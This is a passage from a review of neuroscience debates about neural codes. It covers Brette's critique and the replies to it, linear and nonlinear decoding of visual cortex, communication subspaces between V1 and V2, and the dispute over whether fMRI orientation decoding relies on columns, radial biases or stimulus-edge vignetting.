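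They accuse Brette of a category mistake about circular causes. The concept of coding is linear, running from input to output, but the machinery that carries it out need not be. Each pair of elements could have a one-way relation of encoding and decoding while the whole system forms loops. Engineers also approximate continuous, circular systems very well by repeating simple steps, and deep learning researchers have used this method to produce handwriting, speech and robotic control.

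Brette answers that neuroscientists normally say a neuron encodes something outside the brain, not another neuron, so a chain of pairwise codes is not the theory he was criticising. He then describes three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them could turn without the third, but all three together are stuck, because gears that touch must turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise and the second anticlockwise, the third would have to do both. Studying each pair in isolation would not reveal this.

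He is right about isolated pairs, but the explanation of why the gears jam uses only the rule for two touching gears and a list of which gears touch. Together, the pairwise relations determine what the whole system does, which is close to what Barack and Jaegle said about loops. The example shows that analyzing a single pair is not enough, but it does not show that analysis into one-way steps gets the causes wrong.

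Brette concedes more about functions than he acknowledges. He tells another commentator, Aranyosi, that components do have a role in the system, and that he objects to studying them in isolation. Such a role is the kind of function that Barack and Jaegle were defending. Barack and Jaegle say they disagree with his claim that only individual spikes, not rates or averages, can be causes, but they leave it unanswered for lack of space.

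### Causal tests and the parking lot

Roberto Gulli's commentary, *Beyond metaphors and semantics*, offers neuroscientists a framework for causal inference. According to Brette, Gulli thinks the target article exposes a trivial fallacy, confusing correlation with causation, and proposes a checklist of further tests so that researchers can infer causes from several kinds of evidence together. In another commentary, Jones and Kording also want to supplement correlations with interventions, though they note that such experiments are rare.

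Brette replies that in many systems the relation between two components does not have the form "A causes B", so a checklist for establishing causation is irrelevant. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Those who arrive early always find a space, and an employee who decides to come earlier will find one too. Both observation and intervention therefore support the claim that arriving early causes people to find a space. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but if they all did, two of them would still have nowhere to park.

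The boss had good evidence, and Brette admits that the causal claim is correct when all else is equal. The mistake was to extend a result about one employee to all twelve at once. Likewise, an experimenter who changes the activity of one brain area and sees the animal's choices change has learned only that the activity makes a difference while the rest of the brain works as it does now. Gulli's kind of test is still useful for finding out whether behaviour depends on that activity, but it does not explain how the system is organised or predict what would happen if other areas changed as well.

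Brette would prefer researchers to build a model of the whole system that fits all the measurements. But two models can fit the same recordings and predict different effects from the same perturbation. Researchers would have to perturb the brain to choose between them, so Brette's alternative needs interventions as much as Gulli's does.

### Codes, algorithms and bureaucrats

In the commentary *Not just a bad metaphor*, Reeke (2019) agrees with Brette that codes fail to explain brain function, but adds his own objection that codes imply algorithms, which compute their outputs without reference to what the signals mean. A pocket calculator, for instance, adds prices and temperatures in the same way. Reeke holds that the brain contains no algorithms in this sense, and instead operates on signals that already have meaning, in no predefined sequence.

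Even if Reeke is right about algorithms, that probably doesn't rule out neural codes. Barack and Jaegle observe that one variable can carry Shannon information about another without being part of an algorithm. In the stretch reflex, for example, the sensory neuron's spikes carry information about the muscle whether or not the reflex counts as a computation.

Brette agrees that coding and the computer metaphor are closely linked, but he thinks the problem predates computers, because the physiologist Edgar Adrian was using the coding metaphor in the early twentieth century. He proposes that neuroscientists who talk of codes picture the brain as a bureaucracy. One official looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes it to another, who reads it and fills in the next form. Reading a form does not change it, a form can sit on a desk for any length of time, and no official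 acts without input from outside.

Brette applies this comparison to the finding that V1 neurons change their tuning with the task an animal is doing. If their activity is a code, its meaning depends on the task. Gilbert and Li, in a 2013 review, suggest that higher areas can interpret the signal V1 sends back because they sent the instruction that changed it. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send conflicting instructions, and what coordinates them. These are good questions for anyone who explains the changes by instructions from higher areas. But comparing a code to a form that can wait on a desk is unfair to coding in general, because a code can depend on timing. In one version of de-Wit and colleagues' thermostat, for example, the heater responds only to the precise timing of the pulses.

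### How much Brette's response concedes

Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that a code requiring a decoder inside the head would lead to a homunculus, but thinks Brette is "preaching to the converted". In his view, cognitive scientists already follow Turing, who studied what algorithms can do, more than Shannon, who studied the transmission of messages. He considers it harmless to call activity along the sensory pathways a neural code. Brette largely accepts this for the first stages of sensation. Receptors have to turn light or sound into a biological signal, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it makes sense to ask about noise and redundancy there. Brette denies that the same framework extends to perception and thought, where the supposed message might be "tree", because the brain may construct such categories itself rather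 than receive them as messages from the world.

Several commentators took Brette to be rejecting representations altogether. He says he is not, and his own example shows why he can't reject them entirely. After hearing a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, a cat can direct its eyes to where the click came from. It can't do this by turning its head until the sound is equally loud in both ears, because the sound is already over. Brette concludes that the cat's behaviour depends on the source's position, an abstract property of the signals, and that talk of representation is right to this extent. He insists that this behavioural evidence does not show that any neuron encodes the position.

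That is true of any single neuron. But after the click ends, something in the cat must still differ depending on whether the click came from the left or the right, and it must steer the eyes accordingly. Brette would call it a process, and he favours the proposal of two commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, that representations are anticipations of what the animal could do next. An experimenter could still try to find the activity that differs, decode the click's position from it, and test whether changing it redirects the cat's gaze. Brette gives no reason in his response to expect this experiment to fail, and he admits that the process view so far raises more questions than it answers.

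## Limiting the decoder to what a downstream area could compute

An unlimited decoder could recover object categories even from the retina, so many neuroscientists count information as available to the brain only if a decoder can recover it with an operation that a downstream neuron could plausibly perform. They usually use linear decoders because a neuron works in a similar way, weighting incoming spikes by the strength of each synapse and firing when the total is large enough. So if a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron with the right inputs and synapses could extract the information in one step.

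### Vision as a change of format

In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe vision as a series of changes to the format of the information that the retina supplies. They picture the activity of a population as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. One view of a face gives one point, and all the possible views, as the face turns, moves or comes closer, form a curved surface. In the retina, the surfaces for different faces wrap around one another like sheets of paper crumpled into a single ball. A linear decoder can only draw a flat boundary, the set of points where w·r equals its cut-off, and no flat boundary can separate all the views of one face from all the views of another while the surfaces are in this state, a problem DiCarlo and Cox call object tangling. In their account, the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4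 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), gradually untangles the surfaces until a flat boundary can separate them.

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, had already tried a linear decoder at the end of this stream. They recorded from more than 300 sites in IT while two monkeys held their gaze still and were shown 77 greyscale pictures of objects. Using spike counts from 256 of these sites, the decoder sorted the pictures into eight groups, such as human faces, vehicles and foods, with 94 per cent accuracy on single presentations (chance was 12.5 per cent). It also identified the individual picture 72 per cent of the time (chance was 1.3 per cent). More elaborate decoders did no better once they had more than 64 sites. Hung and colleagues recorded the sites at different times and combined them as if they were independent,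 so the decoder's input contained no noise correlations between sites.

Hung and colleagues also trained the decoder on objects at one position and size and tested it on the same objects moved or rescaled. Its performance fell by less than 10 per cent. A decoder trained on V1 could tell the original pictures apart, but they say it would not generalise in this way. Decoding was substantially worse when they sorted the objects into eight arbitrary groups. The decoder had the same number of adjustable weights in both cases, so its success with the natural groups also depended on IT's format, which suits some groupings better than others.

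The monkeys had no task, so there was no behaviour to compare with the decoder. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates Accurately Predict*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) made that comparison using monkey neurons and human observers. In 64 tests, 104 people saw pictures for a tenth of a second and had to tell cars from other things, for instance, or one face from seven others. In the harder tests, the objects varied in position, size and pose. Majaj and colleagues scored each test by d′, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart (0 is chance and 5 is nearly perfect). They then showed pictures from the same set to two monkeys, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, and trained a linear decoder for each test.

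A good decoder should do well on the tests people find easy and worse on those they find hard. Individual people's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the whole group, and decoders using 128 IT sites matched the group about as well as an individual did. Decoders using V4, a model of V1 or the raw pixels did not match it as well. Weak decoding alone doesn't explain V4's failure, because its decoders beat people on some of the easy tests and did worse than them on many of the hard ones, and adding more sites could not correct both errors. In a further set of 32 tests with every object at the centre of gaze, the correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

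These results are better evidence about readout than accuracy alone, because a neuron could just as plausibly compute a weighted sum of V4 activity, but that sum predicts the wrong pattern. However, Majaj and colleagues had to assume that monkeys and people find the same tests difficult, and they compared average scores for whole tests, not responses to individual images. About 100 sites were enough to reproduce the human pattern, but Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that matching people's accuracy on single presentations would take about 60,000 neurons. That is a small fraction of the roughly 10 million neurons thought to project out of IT.

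A readout fitted to one set of results is more convincing if it also predicts how behaviour changes when the neurons change. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) combines an existing model linking IT to behaviour with a model of how visual experience alters individual IT neurons. The combined model predicts how people's recognition will change after visual experience without feedback on their answers.

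### Weighted sums that no neuron computes

Requiring a decoder to be linear does not limit its inputs, so a linear decoder that samples all of V1 can be far more precise than a V2 neuron that samples one small patch. Suppose a grating covers 25 such patches, each with the same linear Fisher information J about the grating's orientation and with noise independent of the others. The information adds across patches, so 25J is available to the decoder and J to the V2 neuron. Since the discrimination threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, the V2 neuron's threshold is five times the decoder's.

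A later area could make up for this. De-Wit and colleagues mention that receptive fields, the regions of the visual field to which neurons respond, become larger at later stages. A neuron there could add the outputs of 25 V2 neurons, and a sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. But this takes two steps, and it works only if the V2 neurons pass on the orientation signal rather than some other combination of their inputs. Being able to decode the information linearly from all of V1 therefore doesn't show that V2 could read it in one step.

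It also matters which cells the decoder uses. The connections from V1 to V2 come largely from V1's superficial layers, but an electrode array may also record neurons whose output stays within V1. A decoder that relies on these neurons has the same problem as the early recordings from interneurons in the lateral superior olive. A smaller problem is that a decoder's weights can be negative, like the −0.4 in the two-neuron example. Neurons that project from one cortical area to another are generally excitatory, so a negative weight requires an inhibitory neuron along the way.

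### Information that a weighted sum misses

The linear rule can also be too strict, because neurons can do more than add their inputs. A neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, and inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kriegeskorte and Douglas include radial basis functions among the operations a single neuron could perform. A neuron that computes such a function responds most when its input matches a particular pattern, and less the further the input is from that pattern in any direction. A weighted sum can't do this, because it keeps increasing in one direction.

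A simple case shows how much a linear decoder can miss. Let the response of a model neuron be

r = s·n

where s is the stimulus strength and n is +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. The average response to a stimulus of strength 3 is ½(3) + ½(−3) = 0, and the same is true for every other strength. The tuning curve is flat, so f′ = 0 and the linear Fisher information is zero. But r² = s²n² = s², which gives the size of s exactly on every trial. Only the sign of s is lost.

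A threshold recovers part of the information. If s is either 1 or 3, a cut-off at r = 2 is always right when s is 1 and right half the time when s is 3, which makes it 75 per cent correct overall. Squaring the response first gives 100 per cent. A linear classifier can therefore perform above chance even when the tuning curve is flat, but it can do much worse than it would with one extra operation.

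Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, give a visual version of this example. A model V1 neuron responds positively to a light-to-dark edge at its preferred orientation and negatively to the same edge with light and dark reversed. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the neuron's average response is the same for every orientation, but its variance still depends on orientation. They call the edge's polarity a nuisance variable because it changes the response but is irrelevant to the task, as position is when recognising objects and pitch is when recognising speech. Squaring the response removes the effect of polarity, and the standard model of V1's complex cells, which respond to an edge of either polarity, includes this operation.

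The extra operation is easier than it sounds because neurons cannot fire a negative number of spikes. One neuron can respond when r is positive and another when r is negative, so that their summed firing is |r|. A downstream neuron could compute that sum linearly, because the first two neurons' firing thresholds already supply the nonlinearity. Whether information counts as linearly decodable can therefore depend on whether the experimenter records before or after the thresholding.

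### A test of nonlinear readout in V1

Yang and colleagues turn this into a general theory by letting the brain compute nonlinear functions of the responses, R(r), before it takes a weighted sum:

ŝ = w·R(r) + c

Here ŝ is the animal's estimate of the stimulus and c is a constant. R can include squares such as r₁² and products such as r₁r₂. The theory predicts which of these quantities should vary with the animal's choices if the brain makes the best use of them. With the stimulus held fixed, the correlation between Rₖ and ŝ should equal

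d′ₖ / d′

where d′ₖ is how well Rₖ alone distinguishes the stimuli and d′ is how well the animal does. If a particular product of two responses had a d′ of 0.3 and the animal had a d′ of 1.5, the correlation should be 0.2.

Yang and colleagues argue that a single such square or product can correlate noticeably with the choice, even though there are about N² of them for N neurons, because it fluctuates together with many others. They reason that cortex has many more neurons than the sensory organs that supply it, so much of the information in these quantities must be redundant.

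They tested the prediction in two monkeys with electrode arrays in V1. On each trial, a monkey saw a drifting grating and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow distribution or a wide one with the same mean. The task has the structure r = s·n, because the orientation's deviation from the mean is the width of the distribution multiplied by a random nuisance variable. A large deviation in either direction is more likely under the wide distribution, so the best strategy is to square the deviation and compare it with a cut-off.

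After removing what a linear decoder could extract, Yang and colleagues found further information about the distribution in the squares and products of V1 responses. The more informative squares and products also correlated more strongly with the monkeys' choices. For squares, the predicted and measured correlations with choice were themselves correlated at 0.65 in the first monkey and 0.83 in the second. For products, the figures were 0.53 and 0.72. The slope of this relationship estimates how efficiently the brain decodes V1, with 1 being optimal, and it was 0.75 for the first monkey and 0.96 for the second. The second monkey was right on 76 per cent of trials, compared with 82 per cent for an ideal observer of the gratings, so it probably lost information before or within V1 and very little afterwards.

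To check where the nonlinear information came from, they built artificial trials by taking each neuron's response from a different real trial. When the combined trials had the same category and choice but different orientations, the correlations for squares and products fell to 0.11 or less. When the orientations nearly matched, the relationship remained. The effect therefore came from the random variation in orientation and did not require noise shared by the neurons.

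A rule that counted only linearly decodable information would have excluded signals that closely track these monkeys' choices. But the test cannot show which operation the brain performs. In simulations, an artificial network that used no squares or products internally passed the same test, because combinations of squares and products could approximate its computation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy feedback to V1 could also look like efficient decoding. They expect the method to be of little use for tasks such as object recognition, where the useful functions of the neural responses are too complicated to list.

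### Measuring which patterns reach the next area

Allowing nonlinear readout fixes one fault of the linear rule but weakens the restriction, since a sufficiently complicated R(r) would bring back the retina problem. Researchers can instead record from two areas at once and measure which activity in the first is related to activity in the second. Suppose V2 responds only to the sum of two V1 neurons, r₁ + r₂. If a change of stimulus adds three spikes to neuron 1 and takes three from neuron 2, the sum stays the same, and so does V2's response. An experimenter can still easily decode the change from r₁ − r₂, which the linear rule allows because it is a weighted sum.

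Semedo and colleagues (2019) developed a method for finding the weighted sums of V1 activity that matter for V2, and named them a communication subspace. The experimenter first subtracts each neuron's average response to the stimulus, leaving its fluctuations. Let X be the matrix of V1 fluctuations, with a row for each time window and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for V2. The model is

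Ŷ = XB, with rank(B) = m

The rank m is the number of independent weighted sums of V1 activity that the prediction may use. If m is 1, the predictions for all the V2 neurons are multiples of the same weighted sum. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* (2024) gives the calculation for a sending network and a receiving network. The calculation starts with ordinary regression, B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and keeps the m patterns that account for most of the predicted activity in the receiving network. To choose m, the experimenter increases it until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

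Semedo and colleagues found that a few dimensions of V1 activity were enough to predict V2's fluctuations, fewer than they needed to predict one group of V1 neurons from another. The V1 patterns that best predicted V2 also differed from the largest shared fluctuations within V1. An experimenter may therefore decode a variable from a prominent V1 pattern that has little to do with V2.

Later work has used similar recordings to separate "potent" patterns, which affect the next area, from "null" ones, which do not. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* (2022) used 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2, recorded while anaesthetised primates viewed gratings. For a fair comparison, it compared a random group of 37 V1 neurons with the V2 neurons and with a second random group of 37 V1 neurons. The V1 neurons came from the superficial layers and the V2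 neurons from the middle layers that receive their output. The paper estimates that such local projections make up about 95 per cent of the inputs to V2, and takes this to rule out a strong influence from surrounding areas. The estimate supports that conclusion, but a small share of the inputs could still have a large effect.

These methods are limited as tests of whether V2 could read a variable. A V1 pattern that hardly fluctuates will not help to predict V2, even if V2 would respond strongly to it. The experimenter also records only a tiny fraction of the neurons, so a dimension may be missing just because the relevant cells were not recorded. Regression on simultaneous activity also cannot establish which area influenced the other. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) calls the patterns found by such regressions "additive interaction subspaces"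 instead of "communication subspaces".

That paper also allows for a third set of measurements, such as running speed or pupil size, that may modulate the relationship between two populations. The patterns available to the next area may also depend on the task. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) models a rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex with a few shared dimensions between them and other information private to one area. It uses the model to explore how changing the responsiveness of neurons could control what passes between the areas in different contexts. If real brains work like this, a subspace measured during one task may be the wrong one for another.

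Recent work has also made the measurements easier to compare. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2026) introduces measures of how strongly two areas are related and how closely the related patterns align with the largest patterns of activity. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) derives communication subspaces from the equations of a model circuit, so researchers can compare the model's predictions with recordings.

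### From usable to used

An experimenter could combine these constraints by decoding a variable only from the V1 patterns that predict V2 activity. If the decoder succeeded, that would be good evidence that V2 could use the information, because the decoder would rely only on signals that seem to reach V2. But the same patterns may carry several variables, and the animal may not use the decoded one even if V2 responds to the patterns.

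Hung and colleagues could decode an object's rough position and size from the same IT population they used to distinguish objects. A neuron in prefrontal cortex, which receives input from IT, could learn to read any of these variables. But it could also get an object's position from elsewhere, so decoding position from IT does not show that the brain reads it there. They say that the brain may not rely only on IT neurons and may not use the same coding scheme as their decoder. They also suggest that the synaptic weights between IT and prefrontal cortex might change with the task, so that the same activity supplies an object's category at one moment and its identity at another. The information the brain uses could then change without any change in what an experimenter can decode from IT.

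## Decoding from human brain scans and the orientation dispute

In 2005 two teams decoded orientation from fMRI scans of V1, although researchers had assumed that fMRI was too coarse to detect it. Neurons in V1 that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and in humans the full set of orientations repeats about every 2 millimetres. A standard fMRI voxel is 2 or 3 millimetres wide, so it should contain roughly equal numbers of neurons with each preference and respond about equally to any orientation. Neuroscientists have disagreed since 2005 about which signal the decoders used. Some of the proposed signals would be unavailable to neurons in the next visual area.

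### Two experiments in 2005

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people striped gratings at eight orientations, in a ring around the point they were looking at. For each orientation, a decoder computed a weighted sum of the signals from 400 voxels in V1 and V2, then chose the orientation with the largest sum. Its root-mean-square error was between 18° and 31° depending on the person, whereas guessing would give about 53°.

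The stripes changed position at random each time the grating flashed, so no point in the picture was reliably brighter for one orientation than for another. A linear decoder performed poorly on the pixels of the gratings but succeeded once the pixels had passed through oriented filters and a threshold, which is roughly what V1 neurons do. The voxels therefore seem to contain the result of some visual processing rather than just a copy of the picture.

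Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used only two gratings, tilted 45° to the left or right. The single most selective voxel in V1 identified the grating about 60 per cent of the time, and 20 to 50 voxels together reached about 80 per cent from a single two-second scan. Simple statistics explain most of this improvement. If n voxels have independent noise and are equally informative, the expected accuracy is

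Φ(√n · δ / 2σ)

where δ is the difference between a voxel's average responses to the two gratings, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 60 per cent from one voxel means that δ is about half of σ, and eleven such voxels would reach 80 per cent. Real voxels share noise, and most were less selective than the best one, so it is not surprising that the decoder needed more.

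In a second experiment, Haynes and Rees flashed each grating for 17 milliseconds between masking patterns that hid its orientation. The four participants reported the orientation correctly 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance, while a decoder using 100 voxels from V1 was right about 57 per cent of the time. Decoding from V2 and V3 was not reliably above chance. V1 therefore contained information that the participants could not use to report the orientation. But earlier experiments had found that gratings too fine to see can still produce aftereffects specific to their orientation. The visual system may therefore use such information to adjust itself even when people cannot report it.

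### Uneven sampling of columns

Both teams suggested that voxels sample the columns unevenly. Columns vary in their spacing, and blood vessels may serve some of them better than others. If slightly more than half of the neurons in a voxel prefer left tilts, the voxel will respond slightly more to left tilts, and a decoder can combine many of these small biases. Researchers called this explanation hyperacuity because it implied that fMRI could detect structure smaller than a voxel. That possibility encouraged them to try MVPA on many other parts of the brain.

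Kamitani and Tong simulated coarse voxels sampling a row of columns, and jittered the voxels from trial to trial to imitate small head movements. Decoding was poor when the preferred orientation shifted perfectly regularly from column to column, but about as good as in their real data when they added a little random variation. Haynes and Rees ran a similar simulation based on published maps of monkey cortex. These simulations show that uneven sampling could produce the observed biases, but other mechanisms could produce them too.

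One way to test the explanation is to move the voxels relative to the columns. Kamitani and Tong had in effect done this by training the decoder on one day and testing it on two of their participants 31 and 40 days later. The errors hardly grew (from 17.9° to 18.9° for one person and from 21.0° to 21.7° for the other), which they took as a sign that the signals were physiologically stable. Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, instead saw it as evidence against the explanation. Nobody lies in a scanner in exactly the same position twice, so each voxel would cover a slightly different set of columns on the second day, and biases due to uneven sampling should change.

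Freeman, Heeger and Merriam later tested this more directly by shifting the scanned slices by half a voxel, or 1 millimetre, as Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) recount in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. Decoding accuracy did not change measurably. Roth and colleagues say the shift should have eradicated any information from columns. That seems too strong, because each shifted voxel still shares half its tissue with an original one. But if columns had supplied most of the information, accuracy should at least have fallen.

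### A preference for radial lines

A line is radial if it points towards the centre of gaze. If V1 neurons as a group respond slightly more to radial lines, a decoder can tell orientations apart without detecting columns. A left-tilting grating is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so it produces more activity in the parts of V1 that correspond to those quarters, and a right-tilting one does the same for the other two quarters. These differences extend over centimetres of cortex, so large voxels can easily detect them.

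Freeman and colleagues looked for such a map by rotating a grating through 180° every 24 seconds. If a voxel prefers one orientation, its response should rise and fall every 24 seconds, peaking when the grating reaches that orientation. In a separate session, the same people watched a pair of wedges rotate around the centre of gaze, which revealed the position each voxel responds to. Across V1 in three people, preferred orientation correlated with preferred position at 0.52, as a radial preference predicts.

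To find out whether decoding needs this map, they used the position data to predict the timing of each voxel's wave and subtracted the predicted part. If y is the voxel's response over time and x is a wave with the predicted timing, what remains is

y − (y·x / x·x) x

The subtraction leaves nothing correlated with x. The decoder chose among 16 orientations, so chance was about 6 per cent. Its accuracy was 54 per cent with the full data and 20 per cent after the subtraction. When the researchers shuffled the predicted timings among the voxels before subtracting, accuracy fell only to 43 per cent, so most of the loss was specific to the map.

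The remaining 20 per cent need not come from columns, because measurements of position are noisy and the subtraction could not have removed the whole map. To estimate how much would survive, Freeman and colleagues subtracted one session's position map from another session's position data, which do not depend on orientation columns. After they matched the initial accuracies, a similar amount of decodable information remained. The comparison used data from two people and a 68 per cent confidence interval, so it could have missed a modest contribution from columns.

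They also tested whether the map alone is enough to decode orientation. They averaged voxels that respond to similar positions, which would cancel most random biases from columns but keep the radial preference. Decoding stayed well above chance even with very few averaged signals, but fell to chance when they did the same amount of averaging across random voxels.

These results are hard to reconcile with a check that Kamitani and Tong had made. They divided the voxels into 16 groups by their angle around the centre of gaze and made each group's average response identical on every trial. The typical error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they concluded that a radial preference contributed little. Their method would not, however, remove a coarse bias that changes with distance from the centre of gaze. In a commentary on the 2011 results, Clifford, Mannion and colleagues (2011) asked *Are coarse-scale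 orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?*

### The search for finer signals

Swisher and colleagues (2010) tried to identify the scale of the signal by filtering the images. Blurring out fine detail made decoding worse, but removing the coarse variation left decoding well above chance. They concluded that the decoder relied on irregularities in the columns and the blood vessels that supply them. Their high-resolution imaging of cats and humans also found orientation information at scales from single columns up to several millimetres, so the cortex does contain fine signals.

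Freeman and colleagues repeated the filtering and got the same result. But they got almost the same result when they decoded the position of the wedges, which could not depend on orientation columns, because a large map also contains fine detail. Across V1 and its neighbour V2, preferred position rises steadily and then reverses at the border, like a triangular wave. Such a wave is a sum of smooth waves, one with the full period and others with a third of it, a fifth of it and so on. A filter that removes only the coarsest of these leaves the rest for the decoder, so decoding that survives filtering could come from either columns or large maps.

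Other researchers tried to design stimuli that a radial preference could not distinguish. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, used 2-millimetre voxels and, among other patterns, gratings balanced around the vertical and horizontal. They concluded that orientation decoding does not depend on a map across the whole of V1. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) explains the advantage of spirals. The lines of a logarithmic spiral keep a constant angle to the radial direction. If one spiral's lines are 45° clockwise from radial and another's are 45° anticlockwise, the two are at right angles to each other everywhere and equally far from radial, so a radial preference produces equal responses to both.

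A decoder can tell these spirals apart, but the signal it uses may still be coarse. Up and to the right of the centre of gaze, the radial direction is a 45° diagonal, so one spiral is vertical there and the other horizontal. Up and to the left, they swap. If part of V1 preferred vertical lines, the two spirals would produce different large-scale patterns. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam (2013), in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex*, described such a vertical preference near the centre of gaze. Decoding the spirals rules out a purely radial explanation but not a combination of coarse preferences.

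### The edge of the picture

Carlson (2014) proposed that the coarse bias comes from the edge of the stimulus. A grating on a screen always has an edge, and V1 neurons whose receptive fields cross it respond to both the stripes and the edge. The strength of their response depends on the angle between the two. A voxel near the edge can therefore appear to prefer an orientation even if its neurons have no preference overall.

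Roth and colleagues worked out why. An endless grating contains one orientation and one stripe width. A grating seen through an opening is the stripes multiplied by the shape of the opening, which spreads energy to other orientations and stripe widths in a direction that depends on the edge. Roth and colleagues named this effect vignetting. It occurs wherever contrast changes, even gradually. Freeman and colleagues had blurred the edge as a control, but blurring spreads the effect over a larger part of the visual field without removing it.

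Critics had suggested that the bias in Carlson's simulation was an artefact of the simulated filters. Roth and colleagues therefore built a model of V1 whose filters covered all orientations evenly, and summed the filters' responses to imitate voxels. With the 2011 gratings, these simulated voxels responded more strongly to radial lines, as real voxels had, although they should have had no preference.

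They then tested the model on thirteen people by covering a grating with a second pattern. The model predicted that voxels would prefer radial lines if the second pattern consisted of rings around the centre of gaze, and lines at right angles to the radial direction if it consisted of wedges pointing inwards. The voxels' preferences did switch by 90°. A decoder trained on one pattern performed below chance on the other because its answers tended to be perpendicular to the correct orientation. When the researchers shifted the labels by 90°, it did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same pattern.

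The experiment shows that edges can control what the decoder detects, at least when there are many of them. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to earlier results with a single ring. The model's predictions for individual voxels correlated with the measurements at only 0.26 and 0.20, though noise in several separate scanning sessions would reduce those correlations. Roth and colleagues found no sign of columns, even when they reduced the voxel size from 2 to 0.9 millimetres, which should have made a signal from columns stronger.

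Wardle and colleagues (2017) had already challenged Carlson's explanation. They used each voxel's receptive field to find which parts of a ring-shaped grating supported decoding. Orientation was decodable throughout the ring, and decoding did not peak at the outer edge, although Carlson's account predicts that it would. They concluded that edge-related activity is not necessary for decoding. This is good evidence against an explanation based only on edges, but weaker evidence against a contribution from vignetting, because a voxel centred well inside the ring may have a receptive field large enough to reach an edge.

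Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, applied a model of orientation selectivity to a very large set of fMRI responses to natural scenes rather than gratings. They found a preference for radial lines throughout V1 that vignetting cannot explain. They also report that the spatial pattern of this preference differs from what uneven sampling of columns would produce. Two of the three had argued in 2018 that vignetting could account for the preference, so the 2022 finding substantially corrects their earlier view.

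Vignetting also affects recordings of single neurons. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* (2023) examined 363 neurons in a visual structure of the mouse midbrain. Neurons whose receptive fields lay at the edge of a grating responded more strongly and appeared more selective for orientation than they did without an edge. An experimenter using such a grating could overestimate these neurons' orientation tuning.

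Eye movements are another possible source of decodable information. If people's eyes drift along the stripes, the image moves across the retina differently for each orientation. Kamitani and Tong argued against this explanation by showing a different grating on each side of the visual field. Decoding from each half of the brain identified the orientation on the opposite side 96 per cent of the time but the orientation on the same side only 55 per cent of the time, whereas eye movements would have affected both. *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* (2018) supports their argument for people who watch passively. But *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* (2019) reports that eye movements can be a confound when people have to attend to the gratings, as they do in many experiments.

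### What is settled about orientation

Coarse signals are enough to decode orientation from human V1 with standard scans, and they probably supply most of the information decoders use. Vignetting can create or reverse these signals, but V1 also has a radial preference that does not depend on vignetting. It is still unclear whether columns add anything at standard resolution. Roth and colleagues found no evidence that they do, but could not exclude a small contribution.

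Many conclusions hold whichever explanation is right. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlapping gratings and asked them to attend to one. V1 activity shifted towards the pattern for the attended orientation, so attention affects V1 regardless of what the decoder detects. Likewise, in the experiment with invisible gratings, V1's response varied with orientation even though people could not report it.

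The dispute matters more for claims about what information the brain uses. A V2 neuron samples only a small patch of V1, so it cannot compare activity in opposite quarters of the visual field as the decoder does. It could instead read orientation from the orientation-selective neurons within that patch. The decoder and V2 may therefore get information about orientation from different signals in V1. Freeman and colleagues note that people are better at judging radial orientations in peripheral vision, which suggests that the neural bias may affect behaviour. But the bias could make some orientations easier to judge without the brain using it to identify which orientation is present.

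### Motion and faces

fMRI decoding sometimes works better in areas where recordings of single neurons show less selectivity for the decoded feature. Seymour and colleagues' decoder, described earlier, was more accurate for motion in V1 than in MT, although far more MT neurons are selective for direction. (fMRI researchers usually refer to MT+, the human region that includes MT and its neighbours.) Uneven sampling of columns probably does not explain this result because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, V1 has no columns for direction of motion.

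Wang and colleagues found a bias in V1, V2 and V3, but not in MT+, that resembles vignetting. The bias depended on the shape of the opening through which people saw the moving pattern, and responses were largest near the edge where the motion began. The decoder may therefore have done better in V1 because it could use the difference in activity between edges.

The opposite mismatch occurs with faces, where fMRI can miss information that single neurons carry. Dubois and colleagues (2015), as described earlier, could not decode face identity from fMRI in monkeys. They could decode the direction a face was pointing, and could do so in all the face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond mainly to faces. In one of these patches, single neurons carry information about both viewpoint and identity, but only viewpoint could be decoded from fMRI. A general problem with the scans in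 that patch would have impaired the decoding of both.

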